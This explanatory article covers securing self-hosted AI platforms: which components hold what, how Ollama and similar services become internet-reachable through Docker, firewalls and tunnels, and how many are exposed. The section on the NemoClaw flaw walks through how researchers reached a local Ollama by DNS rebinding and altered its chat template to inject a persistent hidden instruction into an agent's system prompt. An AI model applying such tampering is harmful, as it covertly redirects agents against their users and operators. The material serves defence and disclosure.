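# Securing AI platforms as production systems: authentication, network isolation and reduced exposure

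## The parts of an AI platform and what each one holds

An AI platform is the set of servers and tools that an organisation uses to run artificial intelligence models and the workflows built on them. Some organisations rent the whole platform from a cloud provider. Many assemble their own, largely from open-source software: a web page where staff type questions, a machine with graphics processors (GPUs) that runs a model, a database of company documents, and the services that connect them. The organisation may run the models itself, or an outside provider may run them and charge by use. Many platforms combine the two arrangements.

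Each part is an ordinary network service that listens on a port, accepts requests and acts on them, much as a mail server or a payment database does. Securing it therefore involves the same questions of who can connect, who can log in, and what a logged-in user may do, but each login now gives access to more. Microsoft (2026) argues that these services "concentrate credentials, data access, model connectivity, and execution privileges". Microsoft sells security software, so it has a reason to say this, but the products' own documentation supports the claim fairly well.

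### The path of a question

Suppose an employee in purchasing wants to know how much notice a supplier's contract requires. The employee opens the company's chat page, which runs on Open WebUI, a self-hosted interface that looks much like commercial chatbots. Its default port is 8080, according to Open WebUI's *Environment Variable Configuration*, but the container setup in Docker's *Open WebUI integration* publishes it on port 3000.

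Once an employee logs in and starts typing, the interface holds an account, the text of the conversation and any files the employee uploads. It also holds the addresses and credentials of the systems it connects to. Open WebUI's *Reference* covers settings for model servers, vector databases, cloud file storage and login directories. Administrators can also install Tools and Functions, small plug-ins that run Python code on the server with the same access as the application itself. Open WebUI's *Security Policy* treats this as intended behaviour and equates permission to create Tools with shell access, the ability to type commands on the machine. Only administrators have this permission by default, so an administrator's password for the chat page is in effect also a login to the server.

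The model was not trained on the contract, so the interface first looks for it, using a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Software converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a vector database returns the stored passages whose embeddings are closest to it. The database in this stack is Qdrant, on ports 6333 and 6334. It usually stores the passages as readable text beside their embeddings, so it is effectively a second copy of the company's documents. Qdrant warns in its tutorial for self-hosted servers that anyone with network access can read, write or delete all the data if the operator has not turned on authentication. Write access is as worrying as read access, because someone who changes "ninety days" to "thirty" in a stored passage changes the answer the purchasing department will get.

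The chat interface now sends the question and passages to the gateway, LiteLLM, on port 4000. A gateway gives every application in the company one address for many models. The chat interface also presents a virtual key, a credential that the gateway issued. LiteLLM checks that the key is valid, covers the requested model and has budget left. If an outside provider runs the model, LiteLLM then attaches the organisation's real key for that provider and forwards the request.

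Neither the employee nor the chat interface ever has the real key. This is the main attraction of the arrangement, but it also puts all the real keys in one place. According to LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*, the feature requires a Postgres database and a master key, which can create further keys. LiteLLM's sample installation file describes the database as the store for models, virtual keys and spend logs. Administrators can add models and invite users through web pages on the same port, according to LiteLLM's *Quick Start*. Microsoft advises organisations to treat gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores". Security teams usually reserve the tier 0 label for systems that control all the others, such as the directory of staff logins.

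Contracts are confidential, so the company has configured the gateway to send this request to a model server on its own premises. In this example the server is Ollama, which listens on port 11434. vLLM, a model server built for heavier traffic, usually listens on port 8000. The model server loads the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, into GPU memory and generates the answer.

Ollama serves its management interface and chat function on the same port. Its current API reference lists requests to create, copy, delete, pull and push models alongside those to generate text, and deleting a model takes a single request. The weights are files in an ordinary directory. GPU time is valuable to an intruder whichever model is installed, but copying the weights of a public model gains them little. Weights that the organisation has spent months training on its own data may be among its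 most valuable files.

The system answers "ninety days", and the employee then asks it to draft the notice and file it. A language model only produces output, so it can only output a request for a tool, which other software carries out. An MCP server offers such tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI agents to outside systems. Open WebUI can call MCP servers with the permissions of the user who asked, according to its *Reference*. The MCP server often also holds its own credential for the calendar, ticket system or document store it connects to.

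Behind the filing tool there may be a workflow builder, which chains together steps such as fetching the contract, asking a model for a draft, saving the draft and emailing the contract manager. Langflow is one such product, and Langflow's *Block custom components* mentions that a Langflow project can offer an MCP endpoint over HTTP. Another is n8n, whose default port is 5678 according to Codecademy's *How to Run n8n with Docker (Beginner's Guide)*. Workflows need credentials for the email and file systems they use, so these products collect them. They also run code. Langflow's *Security* page calls the product a "code execution platform", in which users write Python that has full access to the server's process, files and network. Langflow does not isolate users of one process from each other.

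### Supporting tools and the whole stack

The purchasing employee never touches the remaining three parts, which engineers use to build and adapt models. In a notebook, usually Jupyter, a data scientist types code into a web page and runs it on a remote machine. An experiment tracker such as MLflow records the settings and results of each training run, often with the resulting model files. A cluster scheduler such as Ray accepts jobs and spreads them over many machines.

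Notebooks and schedulers exist to run code on request, so an intruder can use them without exploiting a flaw. Experiment trackers are mostly harmless by comparison, but one of them, MLflow, now has a gateway feature too. Its key-rotation guide describes provider keys stored in its database, encrypted under a single passphrase. A company that believes all its provider keys are in LiteLLM may want to check MLflow's database as well.

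*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much of this software is for management rather than answering questions. Hou, Han and colleagues extracted 158 endpoints, the addresses to which a program can send requests, from the official documentation of 15 frameworks for running language models. Of these, 23 generate text or chat responses, 28 load, list, delete or inspect models, 19 handle files, and 16 manage Jupyter sessions, kernels (the processes that run a notebook's code) and clusters. These counts don't measure how dangerous any endpoint is, but they show that opening "the model's API" to a network can also expose functions for managing models, files and running code.

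Hou and colleagues divide the stack into inference engines, serving frameworks, user interfaces and developer tools. The table below also includes gateways, vector databases and MCP servers, which are not among the frameworks they cover. Ollama and vLLM share a row because both load a model and answer requests for its output. The ports listed are the usual defaults, which operators can change.

| Part | What it does | Example | Usual port | What its management interface can do | What an intruder gains |
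|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | Takes questions from staff and shows answers | Open WebUI | 8080, often published as 3000 | Manage users and connections; install plug-ins that run code | Prompts, uploaded documents, connection keys; code execution with an administrator's account |
| Vector database | Finds stored passages that resemble a question | Qdrant | 6333 and 6334 | Create and delete collections; download and restore snapshots | Company documents, and the power to alter what the model reads |
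| Gateway | Forwards requests to several model providers | LiteLLM | 4000 | Issue keys, add models, manage users and budgets | Provider keys, virtual keys, prompts in transit |
| Model server | Loads a model and generates output | Ollama, vLLM | 11434 (Ollama), 8000 (vLLM) | Pull, create, copy, delete and push models (Ollama) | GPU time, model weights |
| MCP server | Offers tools or data to AI agents | A Langflow project's MCP endpoint; many are in-house | None fixed | Varies; often change which tools it offers | Whatever the tools can reach, and the credentials for it |
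| Workflow builder | Chains models, code and data sources into tasks | Langflow, n8n | 7860 (Langflow), 5678 (n8n) | Edit and run workflows, including their code | Code execution, credentials for every connected system |
| Notebook | Runs code that a user types into a web page | Jupyter | 8888 | Start sessions and kernels; read and write files | Code execution, data sets, GPU time |
| Experiment tracker | Records training runs and their results | MLflow | 5000 | Change or delete runs and registered models; manage provider connections | Model weights, training records, sometimes provider keys |
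| Cluster scheduler | Spreads jobs over many machines | Ray | 8265 for the dashboard and jobs, 8000 for Ray Serve | Submit and stop jobs; deploy applications | Code execution on the cluster, GPU time |

The last column is a slight understatement because it treats each part separately. Code running inside a service can usually read that service's credentials, which give access to the parts in neighbouring rows. For example, an attacker who breaks into the chat interface gets its gateway key, and one who breaks into the gateway gets the password for its Postgres database.

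### Exposure, login and permission

Exposure is the state of being reachable from the public internet, whether or not a login is required. A bank's website is exposed even though it requires a login. Ollama's local interface requires no login, according to Ollama's authentication page, but in a plain installation only programs on the same machine can reach it, because Ollama binds to the address 127.0.0.1 by default. (Hou and colleagues write that Ollama exposes its interface publicly by default, which does not match Ollama's documentation; someone has to make it public.) A self-hosted Qdrant server listens on every network interface and requires no key by default. Qdrant's *Security & Access Control* warns that such an instance may be open to everyone on the internet. Whether it is depends on the firewall in front of it.

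Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines what that caller may do. Qdrant's tutorial shows the difference with two error codes. A request with no key returns 401 "Unauthorized" because the server cannot identify the caller. A request to delete data with a read-only key returns 403 "Forbidden" because the key is valid but does not permit deletion. The same key still allows searches, which is all the chat interface needs to find a contract. Whatever loads new contracts into the database needs a key with write access, which Qdrant can limit to a single collection.

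LiteLLM's authorization rules for a key depend on what the key is used to access, and the differences are easy to miss. For models, LiteLLM looks mainly at the key itself. For the management interface, it looks at the role of the user who owns the key. An administrator's key can therefore create other keys and manage users, even if the administrator meant it only for a chat application. The operator can prevent this by listing the permitted routes on the key. For MCP tools, the owner's rights limit what the key can access but never add to it, and administrators get no automatic access.

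Segmentation divides a network so that each service can reach only the services it needs. In this stack, staff laptops need only the chat interface. The chat interface needs the vector database, the gateway and the MCP servers. The gateway needs the model server and its Postgres database. Only engineers need Jupyter. A segmented network allows only these connections, so an intruder on an MCP server cannot connect to the gateway's database to try a password.

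Egress control applies the same approach to outbound connections. It can make it harder for an intruder to send out stolen keys or download tools. The gateway has to reach the providers whose models the company pays for. Ollama needs internet access to download a model when an administrator installs one, but not to answer questions with a local model. Qdrant can search a collection without any outside connection. Microsoft recommends that organisations block all outbound traffic by default and allow only the few destinations that each service requires.

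### What "production system" means in practice

A production system is one that people depend on, so the organisation looks after it in certain routine ways. A payments team would already know all the practices listed below, and the makers of AI tools recommend many of them for their own products.

- A named person or team owns the service and answers for it.
- The service has an entry in an inventory, with its version, its address and the secrets it holds. Microsoft asks defenders to inventory exposed management interfaces in particular.
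- Everyone logs in under their own name. LiteLLM's administration pages at first accept one shared login, and its *Quick Start* advises replacing it, because a shared login leaves no way to tell which administrator did what.
- Only the callers that need the service can reach it. LiteLLM's *Security Best Practices* recommends a private network, and Langflow's *API keys and authentication* tells operators never to expose its ports directly to the internet without proper security measures, and to put a reverse proxy with a login in front.
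- Somebody patches it on a schedule and knows which version is running. LiteLLM advises pinning an exact release, and sending security notices to both the security team and the platform team.
- It keeps logs of who did what, and somebody reads them. In Qdrant the operator has to switch audit logging on.
- A second person reviews changes that matter, such as a new administrator, a new key or a new workflow with access to customer data.

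## How AI services become reachable from the internet, and how to close the routes

In the purchasing example, nobody outside the company needs to reach the model server, the vector database or the notebooks. Services like these often end up on the internet because somebody made the smallest change that would let one more machine connect. Several kinds of change can expose a server, and one server may have more than one of them, so closing one route can leave another open.

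### From one machine to every machine

A computer usually has several network addresses. One is the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can reach. Another may belong to the office network, and a rented server usually has a public address as well. When a server program starts, it binds to one or more of these addresses and accepts connections only there. If it binds to 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections at all of them.

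By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so attempts to connect from another machine fail with "connection refused". *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026), a guide from the cloud provider centron, explains how to fix this with a single setting, OLLAMA_HOST, but warns that doing so "turns an unauthenticated local API into an unauthenticated network API".

Other guides include this change in their instructions. Drupal's *How to set up a provider*, a guide to connecting the Drupal website software to a model, tells readers to open port 11434 in the server's firewall and then start Ollama on 0.0.0.0. A site that runs on the same machine as Ollama needs neither step, unless one of the two is in a container. The guide's sample output also shows Ollama listening on IPv6, the newer address system, after the change, so a firewall rule that covers only the older IPv4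 would leave the IPv6 route open. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a post on the insecurestack blog, puts much of the blame on cloud providers that promote one-click templates for self-hosted models with little security advice.

A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it its own private network address and loopback address. If Ollama bound to 127.0.0.1 inside a container, even the machine that hosts the container couldn't connect to it. The Ollama image therefore listens on 0.0.0.0 by default. It also runs with root privileges, as the security firm Wiz points out.

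Listening on 0.0.0.0 inside a container does little harm by itself, because Docker blocks outside access to a container's ports until the operator publishes them. Publishing maps a port on the host to a port in the container. Unless the operator specifies a host address, Docker maps the port on all of the host's addresses, which Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* calls "insecure by default". Ollama's documented container commands use `-p 11434:11434`, with no host address. The resulting installation is therefore open to any network that can reach the host, although an ordinary installation of Ollama is private by default.

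Ports published by Docker bypass ufw, the usual host firewall on Ubuntu and Debian, although many operators expect it to block them. ufw filters traffic addressed to the host, but Docker rewrites the destination of a packet for a published port before ufw's rules apply, and Linux then forwards the packet to the container along a different path. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* describes the two products as incompatible for this reason. Virtua Cloud's *Fix Docker Bypassing UFW* confirms that a ufw rule denying the port has no effect on the hosting company's rented servers. ufw's status page can therefore show a port as closed when it is still reachable.

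A cloud provider's firewall is more dependable than one on the machine itself because it runs outside the machine, where Docker can't change it. But it helps only if its rules are narrow. A rule that allows traffic from 0.0.0.0/0 lets anyone on the internet through. (In a firewall rule, the address describes who may connect, while in a bind address, 0.0.0.0 describes where the program listens.) People often add such a rule while debugging, to check whether the firewall is the problem, and forget to remove it.

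Tunnels bypass all of these controls. A tunnel program on the server opens an outbound connection to a relay company, which gives the operator a public web address and sends visitors' requests back through the connection. This makes the service public even if Ollama listens only on 127.0.0.1 and the firewall rejects every inbound connection. Ollama's documentation shows how to do this with ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel, and neither example adds a login. Gradio, a toolkit for putting a web page in front of a model, can create a share link that works in much the same way.

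### An Ollama container on a rented GPU machine

Suppose an engineer rents a GPU server with the public address 203.0.113.10. The engineer sets the ufw firewall to allow only incoming SSH connections, then starts Ollama with the documented container command. A stranger sends a request to port 11434.

1. The request reaches the provider's network. The provider's firewall has a leftover rule that admits every port from any source, so the request passes.
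2. At the server, Docker's translation rule changes the destination from 203.0.113.10 to the container's private address, say 172.17.0.2.
3. Linux now handles the request as traffic to forward. The ufw rules cover traffic for the host itself, so they have no effect.
4. The request enters a list of rules called DOCKER-USER, which Docker reserves for the operator and which is empty at first. Docker's own rules come next, and they accept the request because the engineer published the port.
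5. Ollama, listening on every interface inside the container, accepts the connection. It requires no login, so it returns the list of models or deletes one, whichever the stranger asked for.

The engineer could have stopped the request with one change at almost any of these layers.

| Layer | Single change that stops the request | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's firewall | Remove the rule that admits port 11434 | Tunnels; possibly other customers' or colleagues' machines on the provider's internal network |
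| Host firewall (ufw) | None among its ordinary rules | Everything |
| Docker's forwarding rules | Add a rule to DOCKER-USER that drops new connections from the external interface | IPv6, if the rule covers only IPv4 |
| Published port | Publish to 127.0.0.1 only | Programs on the host, and tunnels |
| Container network | Publish nothing, and put the chat interface on the same Docker network | Programs on the host, and other containers on that network |
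| Ollama's bind address | Bind to 127.0.0.1 inside the container | Programs in the container; the chat interface loses access too |
| Login | Publish only a reverse proxy that demands credentials | Anyone with a valid credential, and flaws in the proxy |

Publishing no ports is probably the best choice for this server. Containers on the same Docker network can reach each other's unpublished ports, so Open WebUI can still use Ollama. If a program on the host also needs the model, the engineer can write `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` instead.

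Docker can also make 127.0.0.1 the default for published ports, but this takes two settings, one for Docker's default network and another for networks that users create. Docker Compose, a common tool for starting several containers together, creates a network for each project, so changing only the first setting doesn't affect those projects. Neither setting affects Swarm, Docker's system for running containers across several machines, and Docker always exposes Swarm services on every interface.

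### Local access and DNS rebinding

A port on 127.0.0.1 is still open to every program on the machine. On a developer's laptop, one of those programs is a web browser, which runs untrusted code from websites.

Browsers restrict that code with the same-origin policy, which lets a script freely read responses only from its own page's origin, meaning the same protocol, hostname and port. DNS rebinding works because the policy compares hostnames, not the numerical addresses behind them. DNS translates hostnames into addresses, and an attacker who owns a domain controls the answers for it. When the victim opens the attacker's page, DNS returns the address of the attacker's real server. The attacker then changes the answer to 127.0.0.1. When the script next sends a request to its own hostname, the browser connects to the victim's own machine, and the policy lets the script read the response because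 the hostname hasn't changed.

A local server can defend against this by checking each request's Host header, where the browser writes the hostname, and refusing any name it doesn't recognise. Ollama didn't always do this. Doussot (2024), in *Technical Advisory*, reported a rebinding flaw that let a web page steal files through Ollama, and Ollama fixed it in version 0.1.29. Ollama now accepts its machine's own name, "localhost" and a few local suffixes, but it skips the check when it binds to anything other than a loopback address.

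That exception led to CVE-2026-65105, a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw. NemoClaw runs an AI agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, with Ollama on the same computer as one option for the model. The sandbox is a Docker container and can't reach the computer's 127.0.0.1, so NemoClaw started Ollama on 0.0.0.0. The installer told users that Ollama was on "localhost:11434" but not that it was also listening on the computer's other addresses. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) showed that one visit to a malicious web page gave an attacker full control of Ollama. Other devices on the same network could connect to it directly, without the web page.

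The researchers used this access to change what the agent did. They considered a hidden system prompt, the standing instructions stored with a model, but OpenClaw overrides the stored prompt with its own. They instead altered the model's chat template, which Ollama uses to turn a list of messages into the text the model reads. Their version added an instruction to every system prompt that passed through it. The instruction persisted across conversations, and the model's name and size looked the same. The agent's sandbox did not stop the attack because the model was changed outside it.

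Itach and Luz work for Oasis Security, which sells security for software identities, so it benefits from alarming findings. But NVIDIA acknowledged the flaw and rated its severity 8.1 out of 10. According to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), Luz tested the full attack on macOS with Firefox, and nobody had reported real attacks by August 25. Browsers treat requests to local addresses differently, so the attack may not work equally well in all of them.

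NVIDIA's rating seems to describe a narrower attack than the one in the demonstration. The CVE record, reproduced in stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), lists an attacker on an adjacent network, no user interaction and no effect on integrity. Those values fit a nearby device reading from Ollama directly, but not a web page that the user has to visit or an altered model, which is almost by definition an integrity problem. A security team that prioritizes fixes by these fields could underestimate the risk of tampering.

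It is also unclear which version contains the fix. NVIDIA lists version 0.0.25 as both affected and fixed, so eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) advises administrators to look for the specific code change. Luz gave 0.0.35 as the fixed version for macOS and Linux, and said in August that Windows had no fix. NVIDIA has since changed the Windows setup. The installer bound Ollama to 0.0.0.0 in NVIDIA's older *Use a Local Inference Server*, but in the current *Set Up Ollama* it uses 127.0.0.1 and rejects any Windows copy of Ollama that accepts a request with an untrusted Host header. On Linux and macOS, the sandbox now reaches Ollama through a proxy that requires a token. Because the reported version numbers conflict, checking the bind address is more reliable than checking the version.

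The same exception affects the container on the rented GPU machine. Ollama binds to 0.0.0.0 inside its container, so it skips the Host check even when Docker publishes the port only to 127.0.0.1. This hardly matters on a server where nobody browses the web, but an engineer who forwards the port to a laptop over SSH puts it on the laptop's loopback address, where a browser can reach it. The nginx and tunnel examples in Ollama's documentation also weaken the check by rewriting the Host header to "localhost:11434" before passing requests on, which makes every visitor's request look local.

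### Remedies in order of strength

Removing the service is the strongest remedy, and people probably use it too rarely. The operator loses whatever the service was still doing, which for a forgotten trial is nothing, and stops paying rent on the GPU. But somebody has to know the server exists. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide for operators, specifically mentions rented machines that someone set up "just to test". A deleted service can come back if the template that created it stays in use, and any keys it held remain valid until someone revokes them.

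If people still need the service, binding it to 127.0.0.1 or leaving its container port unpublished takes little effort and normally prevents other machines from connecting directly. Users on other machines then need SSH forwarding, which suits a few engineers better than hundreds of purchasing staff. Browsers and other programs on the same machine remain a risk, as NemoClaw showed. In Docker versions before 28.0.0, machines on the same local network segment can also reach ports published to 127.0.0.1. Custom firewall rules can expose these ports too. Geerling's *Be careful, Docker might be exposing ports to the world* describes ports published only to 127.0.0.1 that were still reachable from the internet, probably because existing rules on the server conflicted with Docker's.

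A private network or virtual private network (VPN) extends access to chosen devices without opening a public port. *Remote Ollama access via Tailscale or WireGuard, no public ports* covers two common products for this. The organisation has to install software on each device and withdraw access when people leave. The main weakness is that everyone on the network may be able to reach the service, including anyone with a stolen laptop. In a typical setup, Ollama no longer binds to loopback and so stops checking the Host header, which makes a browser on any connected laptop a possible way in. Docker warns that even if a container port is published only to the private address, machines on a neighbouring network may still reach it by routing traffic through the host.

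An identity-checking proxy accepts connections from anywhere but forwards only those from callers who prove their identity. It suits staff who work from many places, and it can give each person different permissions, which an ordinary VPN often can't. But it leaves a login page on the internet that someone has to patch, and programs that call the model need credentials they can use without a human. The proxy gives no protection if the model server's own port is also open, because callers can bypass it. It also fails if the operator copies Ollama's nginx example unchanged, because that configuration forwards requests without checking who sent them.

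The weakest of these remedies is an address allowlist, a firewall rule that admits only certain source addresses. It takes little effort to set up and users need no new software. But an address doesn't identify a person. Everyone in an office may share one, including guests on the wireless network, and a home connection's address can change overnight. With Docker, the rule has to go in the provider's firewall or in DOCKER-USER. Rules in DOCKER-USER apply after Docker has translated the destination, so an operator who publishes Ollama on port 8080 has to write the rule for 11434, the port inside the container. A badly written rule can also discard replies to the container's own requests, which breaks model downloads, so Docker recommends putting a rule that accepts established connections before it.

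This order is a rule of thumb. A proxy with individual permissions may well protect a model better than a VPN that the whole company uses. The remedies also combine easily. For example, an allowlist in front of a login proxy blocks a lot of traffic before anyone can try a password.

### Separating management from inference

Most people who can reach a model server only need to send it prompts, but Ollama serves its management interface on the same port, so they can reach that too. The security company Tenable rates unauthenticated access to Ollama 10, its maximum severity score, according to insecurestack.

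Separating management requests from text-generation requests limits the damage when another control fails. In the NemoClaw attack, the web page used a management request to rewrite the chat template. If the page could have reached only text generation, the attacker could have used up GPU time but couldn't have altered the model. Exposing text generation alone is still risky. Cornelißen notes that if an operator has signed the server in to Ollama's cloud service, strangers could run cloud models on the operator's account.

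A reverse proxy can separate Ollama's user functions from its management functions, which Ollama itself does not do. The operator lists the few paths that the chat interface needs, usually those for generating text and listing models, and the proxy blocks everything else. A list of permitted paths is safer than a list of forbidden ones, since a new version of Ollama may add management functions that the forbidden list doesn't cover. Any button for downloading models in the chat interface stops working, so administrators install models over SSH, which is less convenient.

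Some software has this separation built in, such as OxiLLaMa, a small open-source model server that applies different login rules to its administration and inference functions. The server won't start if its administration address is reachable from other machines and the operator hasn't set a token. An operator is much more likely to notice this than a warning in a log.

### Checking from outside

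Configuration files describe what the operator intended, but a server's actual exposure can be very different, as the examples of ufw and Geerling's server show. The only convincing test is to connect from another network. Cornelißen suggests using a phone hotspot, with the VPN switched off, to request Ollama's list of models from the server's public address. The request changes nothing on the server, but people should send it only to machines they are responsible for.

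If the reply contains a list of models, even an empty one, the service is open. A 401 error usually means that a proxy requires credentials. The operator should then try the management paths as well, because a proxy may protect some paths and forward others. NVIDIA's proxy requires its token even for the list of models. "Connection refused" suggests that nothing accepts connections at that address and port.

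A timeout is harder to interpret, because a firewall may have dropped the request, the phone network may block the port, or the server may have been down briefly. Sending the same request from a permitted location at the same time helps rule out an outage. The test also has to cover every other way in, and Cornelißen lists IPv6, other ports, domain names, reverse proxies and tunnels. Scanning the server's ports won't reveal a tunnel, because the tunnel's public address belongs to the tunnel provider. The operator has to look for the tunnel program on the server and check the organisation's accounts with tunnel providers.

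NVIDIA's installer includes another test worth copying for a service that should be local. It sends Ollama a request with an untrusted name in the Host header and checks that Ollama returns a 403 error. Any other response may mean that the check against DNS rebinding is off. All of these tests are worth repeating after every change to the containers, the firewall or the proxy, because starting a container with the old command publishes the port again.

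## How many AI services are exposed, and what happens to them

Companies such as Censys and Shodan scan the whole internet for reachable servers, more or less continuously, and let customers search the results. Most published figures for exposed AI services come from search engines like these. The figures leave little doubt that exposure is common, but the totals for Ollama alone range from about 1,000 to about 300,000 servers.

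### How scanners recognise a product

Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe in *Censys* how their employer finds and identifies online services. A scanner first sends a short connection request to an address and port. If something accepts, the scanner tries the opening messages of likely protocols, such as a request for a web page, and stores the reply. Software then compares the reply with about 10,000 fingerprints, patterns that each identify a product or device.

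Hou and colleagues fingerprinted AI software mostly by its usual port, the title of its web page and the text of the server's response. For example, Ollama answers a plain visit with "Ollama is running", and Open WebUI puts its own name in the page title. That title is the same whether or not the page behind it requires a login. A fingerprint therefore shows that a service is exposed, but finding out whether strangers can use it takes at least one more request.

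Scans miss many services. Censys checks about 200 common ports every day, but it takes nine months to try all 65,535 ports on every address. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that it finds 98% of services on the ten most popular ports and 62% across all ports. Most websites respond properly only to requests that include their domain name, so a scanner has to get those names from other sources, such as public records of security certificates. The IPv6 address range is too large to scan in full, and some networks block known scanners.

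Scans also overcount exposed servers. A search engine may keep listing a server after its owner has switched it off, or list the same server twice. Some machines return nearly identical replies on many ports. Some servers that look like Ollama are honeypots, decoys that record what attackers do.

### The largest academic count

Hou and colleagues searched FOFA, another of these search engines, for the 15 frameworks in their study. As of April 20, 2025, they had 320,102 matches. Ollama accounted for 155,423, Open WebUI for 37,242, the chat program Jan for 28,445, Jupyter for 24,531 and vLLM for 6,077. The United States had the most services (111,728), followed by China (56,593). Over 40% of the services used plain HTTP, which sends prompts and passwords across the internet without encryption.

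The researchers then sampled services from 13 of the frameworks, taking enough from each for a 5% margin of error (384 at most), and sent them requests from the official documentation without logging in. Of the 384 Ollama services, 309 (80.47%) responded. The response rate was 16.22% for Gradio, 13.98% for Jupyter, 2.76% for vLLM (10 of 362) and 0.52% for Open WebUI (2 of 381).

The contrast between Ollama and Open WebUI arises because Ollama has no login, while Open WebUI requires an account. The rate for vLLM, below 3%, is harder to explain. vLLM accepts requests without a key unless the operator sets one, so authentication probably doesn't account for the low rate. Many of the 6,077 entries may have been offline, or may never have been vLLM.

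Among the Ollama services, 75.26% returned their list of models, 57.29% responded to a request for text, 66.67% to a request to download a model and 28.39% to a request to delete one. Hou and colleagues say they sent only harmless, read-only requests, so a response to the deletion request doesn't prove the server would have deleted anything. Only 2.34% gave their version number. An ordinary Ollama server gives out its version as freely as its list of models, so a fault in the testing or decoys that imitate only the popular requests seem more likely explanations than hardening, which is how Hou and colleagues interpret the result.

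The total of 320,102 is less reliable than the response rates. It counts services, and 6,206 of them, all under the domain nellasushi.es, share two IP addresses. The search for Jan matched that word in page titles on port 3000, so it may well have included unrelated pages, and only 5 of the 380 sampled services responded. The paper gives the total as 320,012 in places, but the rows of its table add up to 320,102.

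Durumeric and colleagues, who work for a competitor of FOFA, estimate that only 20% of FOFA's entries were live when they checked and that 65% were unique. Their estimate covers every kind of service, not just AI software. The 20% figure can't be right for the Ollama entries, because four out of five in the sample responded, but it might be right for the other frameworks.

### Why the Ollama counts differ

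In September 2025, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, used Shodan to find 1,139 exposed Ollama servers. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* (2026) compares that count with one of roughly 25,000 in April 2026 and describes a 22-fold increase.

That increase almost certainly didn't happen. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found Ollama on 21,100 hosts on a single day in the same month as the Talos count. Two months earlier, FuzzingLabs' *Vulnerable Ollama instances* (2025) cited an estimate of 270,988 from Shodan, the search engine Talos also used.

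Four more counts complete the range. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a joint project with Censys that ran for most of a year. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* counts servers that the company's own scanner could use without a login. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) cites an estimate by the data security company Cyera. Cornelißen summarises the most recent count, a scan by the security company Rapid7.

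| Who counted | When | Ollama servers | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 20, 2025 | 155,423 | Matching entries in FOFA |
| FuzzingLabs, in *Vulnerable Ollama instances* | July 2025 | 270,988 | Shodan's estimate of all matches, on any port |
| Cisco Talos, according to AI Productivity | September 2025 | 1,139 | Servers found through Shodan |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | 21,100 | Hosts that match, decoys included |
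| Censys | The same day | About 10,600 | The same, without likely decoys |
| Censys | September 2025 | About 1,500 | Servers where a model answered a question |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days, mostly in 2025 | 175,108 | Every host seen at least once |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 | Servers open without a login |
| One researcher, according to AI Productivity | April 2026 | About 25,000 | Servers open without a password |
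| Cyera, according to NewMaxx | May 2026 | About 300,000 | An estimate of exposed servers |
| Rapid7, according to Cornelißen | November 10, 2026 | 7,675 | Open servers in one scan |

The SentinelLABS figure is high because it counts every host that appeared over 293 days, including the 36% that appeared exactly once. Home internet connections often change address, so the total can count one laptop several times. SentinelLABS describes a persistent core of about 23,000 hosts that produced most of the observations.

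Decoys can inflate counts of exposed AI hosts. Censys found that over half of the 21,100 hosts it counted were in one of Amazon's networks, and that more than 70% of the hosts there ran 49 or more services each. At Hetzner, a German hosting company, no host ran more than 26. Few real servers offer 49 services to the public, so Censys removed every host with more than 45 as a likely decoy, which halved the total.

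Censys then asked every model on the remaining servers what its purpose was and what its prompt was. About 1,500 servers answered at least one question. Some slow servers may have timed out, so the number that strangers could use was probably higher. A count that checks only Ollama's default port, 11434, would also be too low, because over a quarter of the Ollama servers in the Censys data were on other ports.

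The best basis for a single figure is the set of counts that cover a short period and exclude servers with a login. These range from 7,675 to about 25,000, so a fair summary is around ten or twenty thousand servers on a given day. The samples that Hou and colleagues tested would imply about 125,000 usable servers, but duplicates and decoys may explain why this is so much higher. Cyera's estimate is close to Shodan's unfiltered one, and it has the same problems if it came from a similar search.

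### Growth across all AI software

A better way to measure growth is to compare two counts by the same company using the same method. Censys (2026) did this for 43 AI tools, including gateways and workflow builders. Its July preview found them on more than 294,000 addresses, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the figures from the final report, published in October 2026, as 267,915 addresses, up from 164,088, for 44 products. The final totals are about a tenth lower, but both versions show growth of a little over 60% in nine months, so the growth rate seems fairly robust.

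These figures depend partly on what counts as AI software. The workflow builder n8n accounts for 113,926 of the addresses, over 40% of the total, but it began as a general automation tool, and some of those servers may never have called a model. Other tools also grew in the July data, Langflow by 169% in nine months and LiteLLM by 97%.

Exposure grew fastest for the agent OpenClaw. Its first release with a control panel came out on January 5, 2026, and Censys found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by April 7. The number had apparently fallen by July. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that n8n's July total was more than twice that of OpenClaw, the next most exposed product, which puts OpenClaw below 57,000. However, the April and July counts may use different definitions of an exposed OpenClaw server.

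These totals include servers that require a login, and exposure doesn't prove that a server is vulnerable. Censys could read the version on 89% of the n8n servers, and 76% of those ran a release affected by at least one critical flaw. The median server was 103 releases behind, or about four months. About two thirds exposed n8n's own port with no reverse proxy in front.

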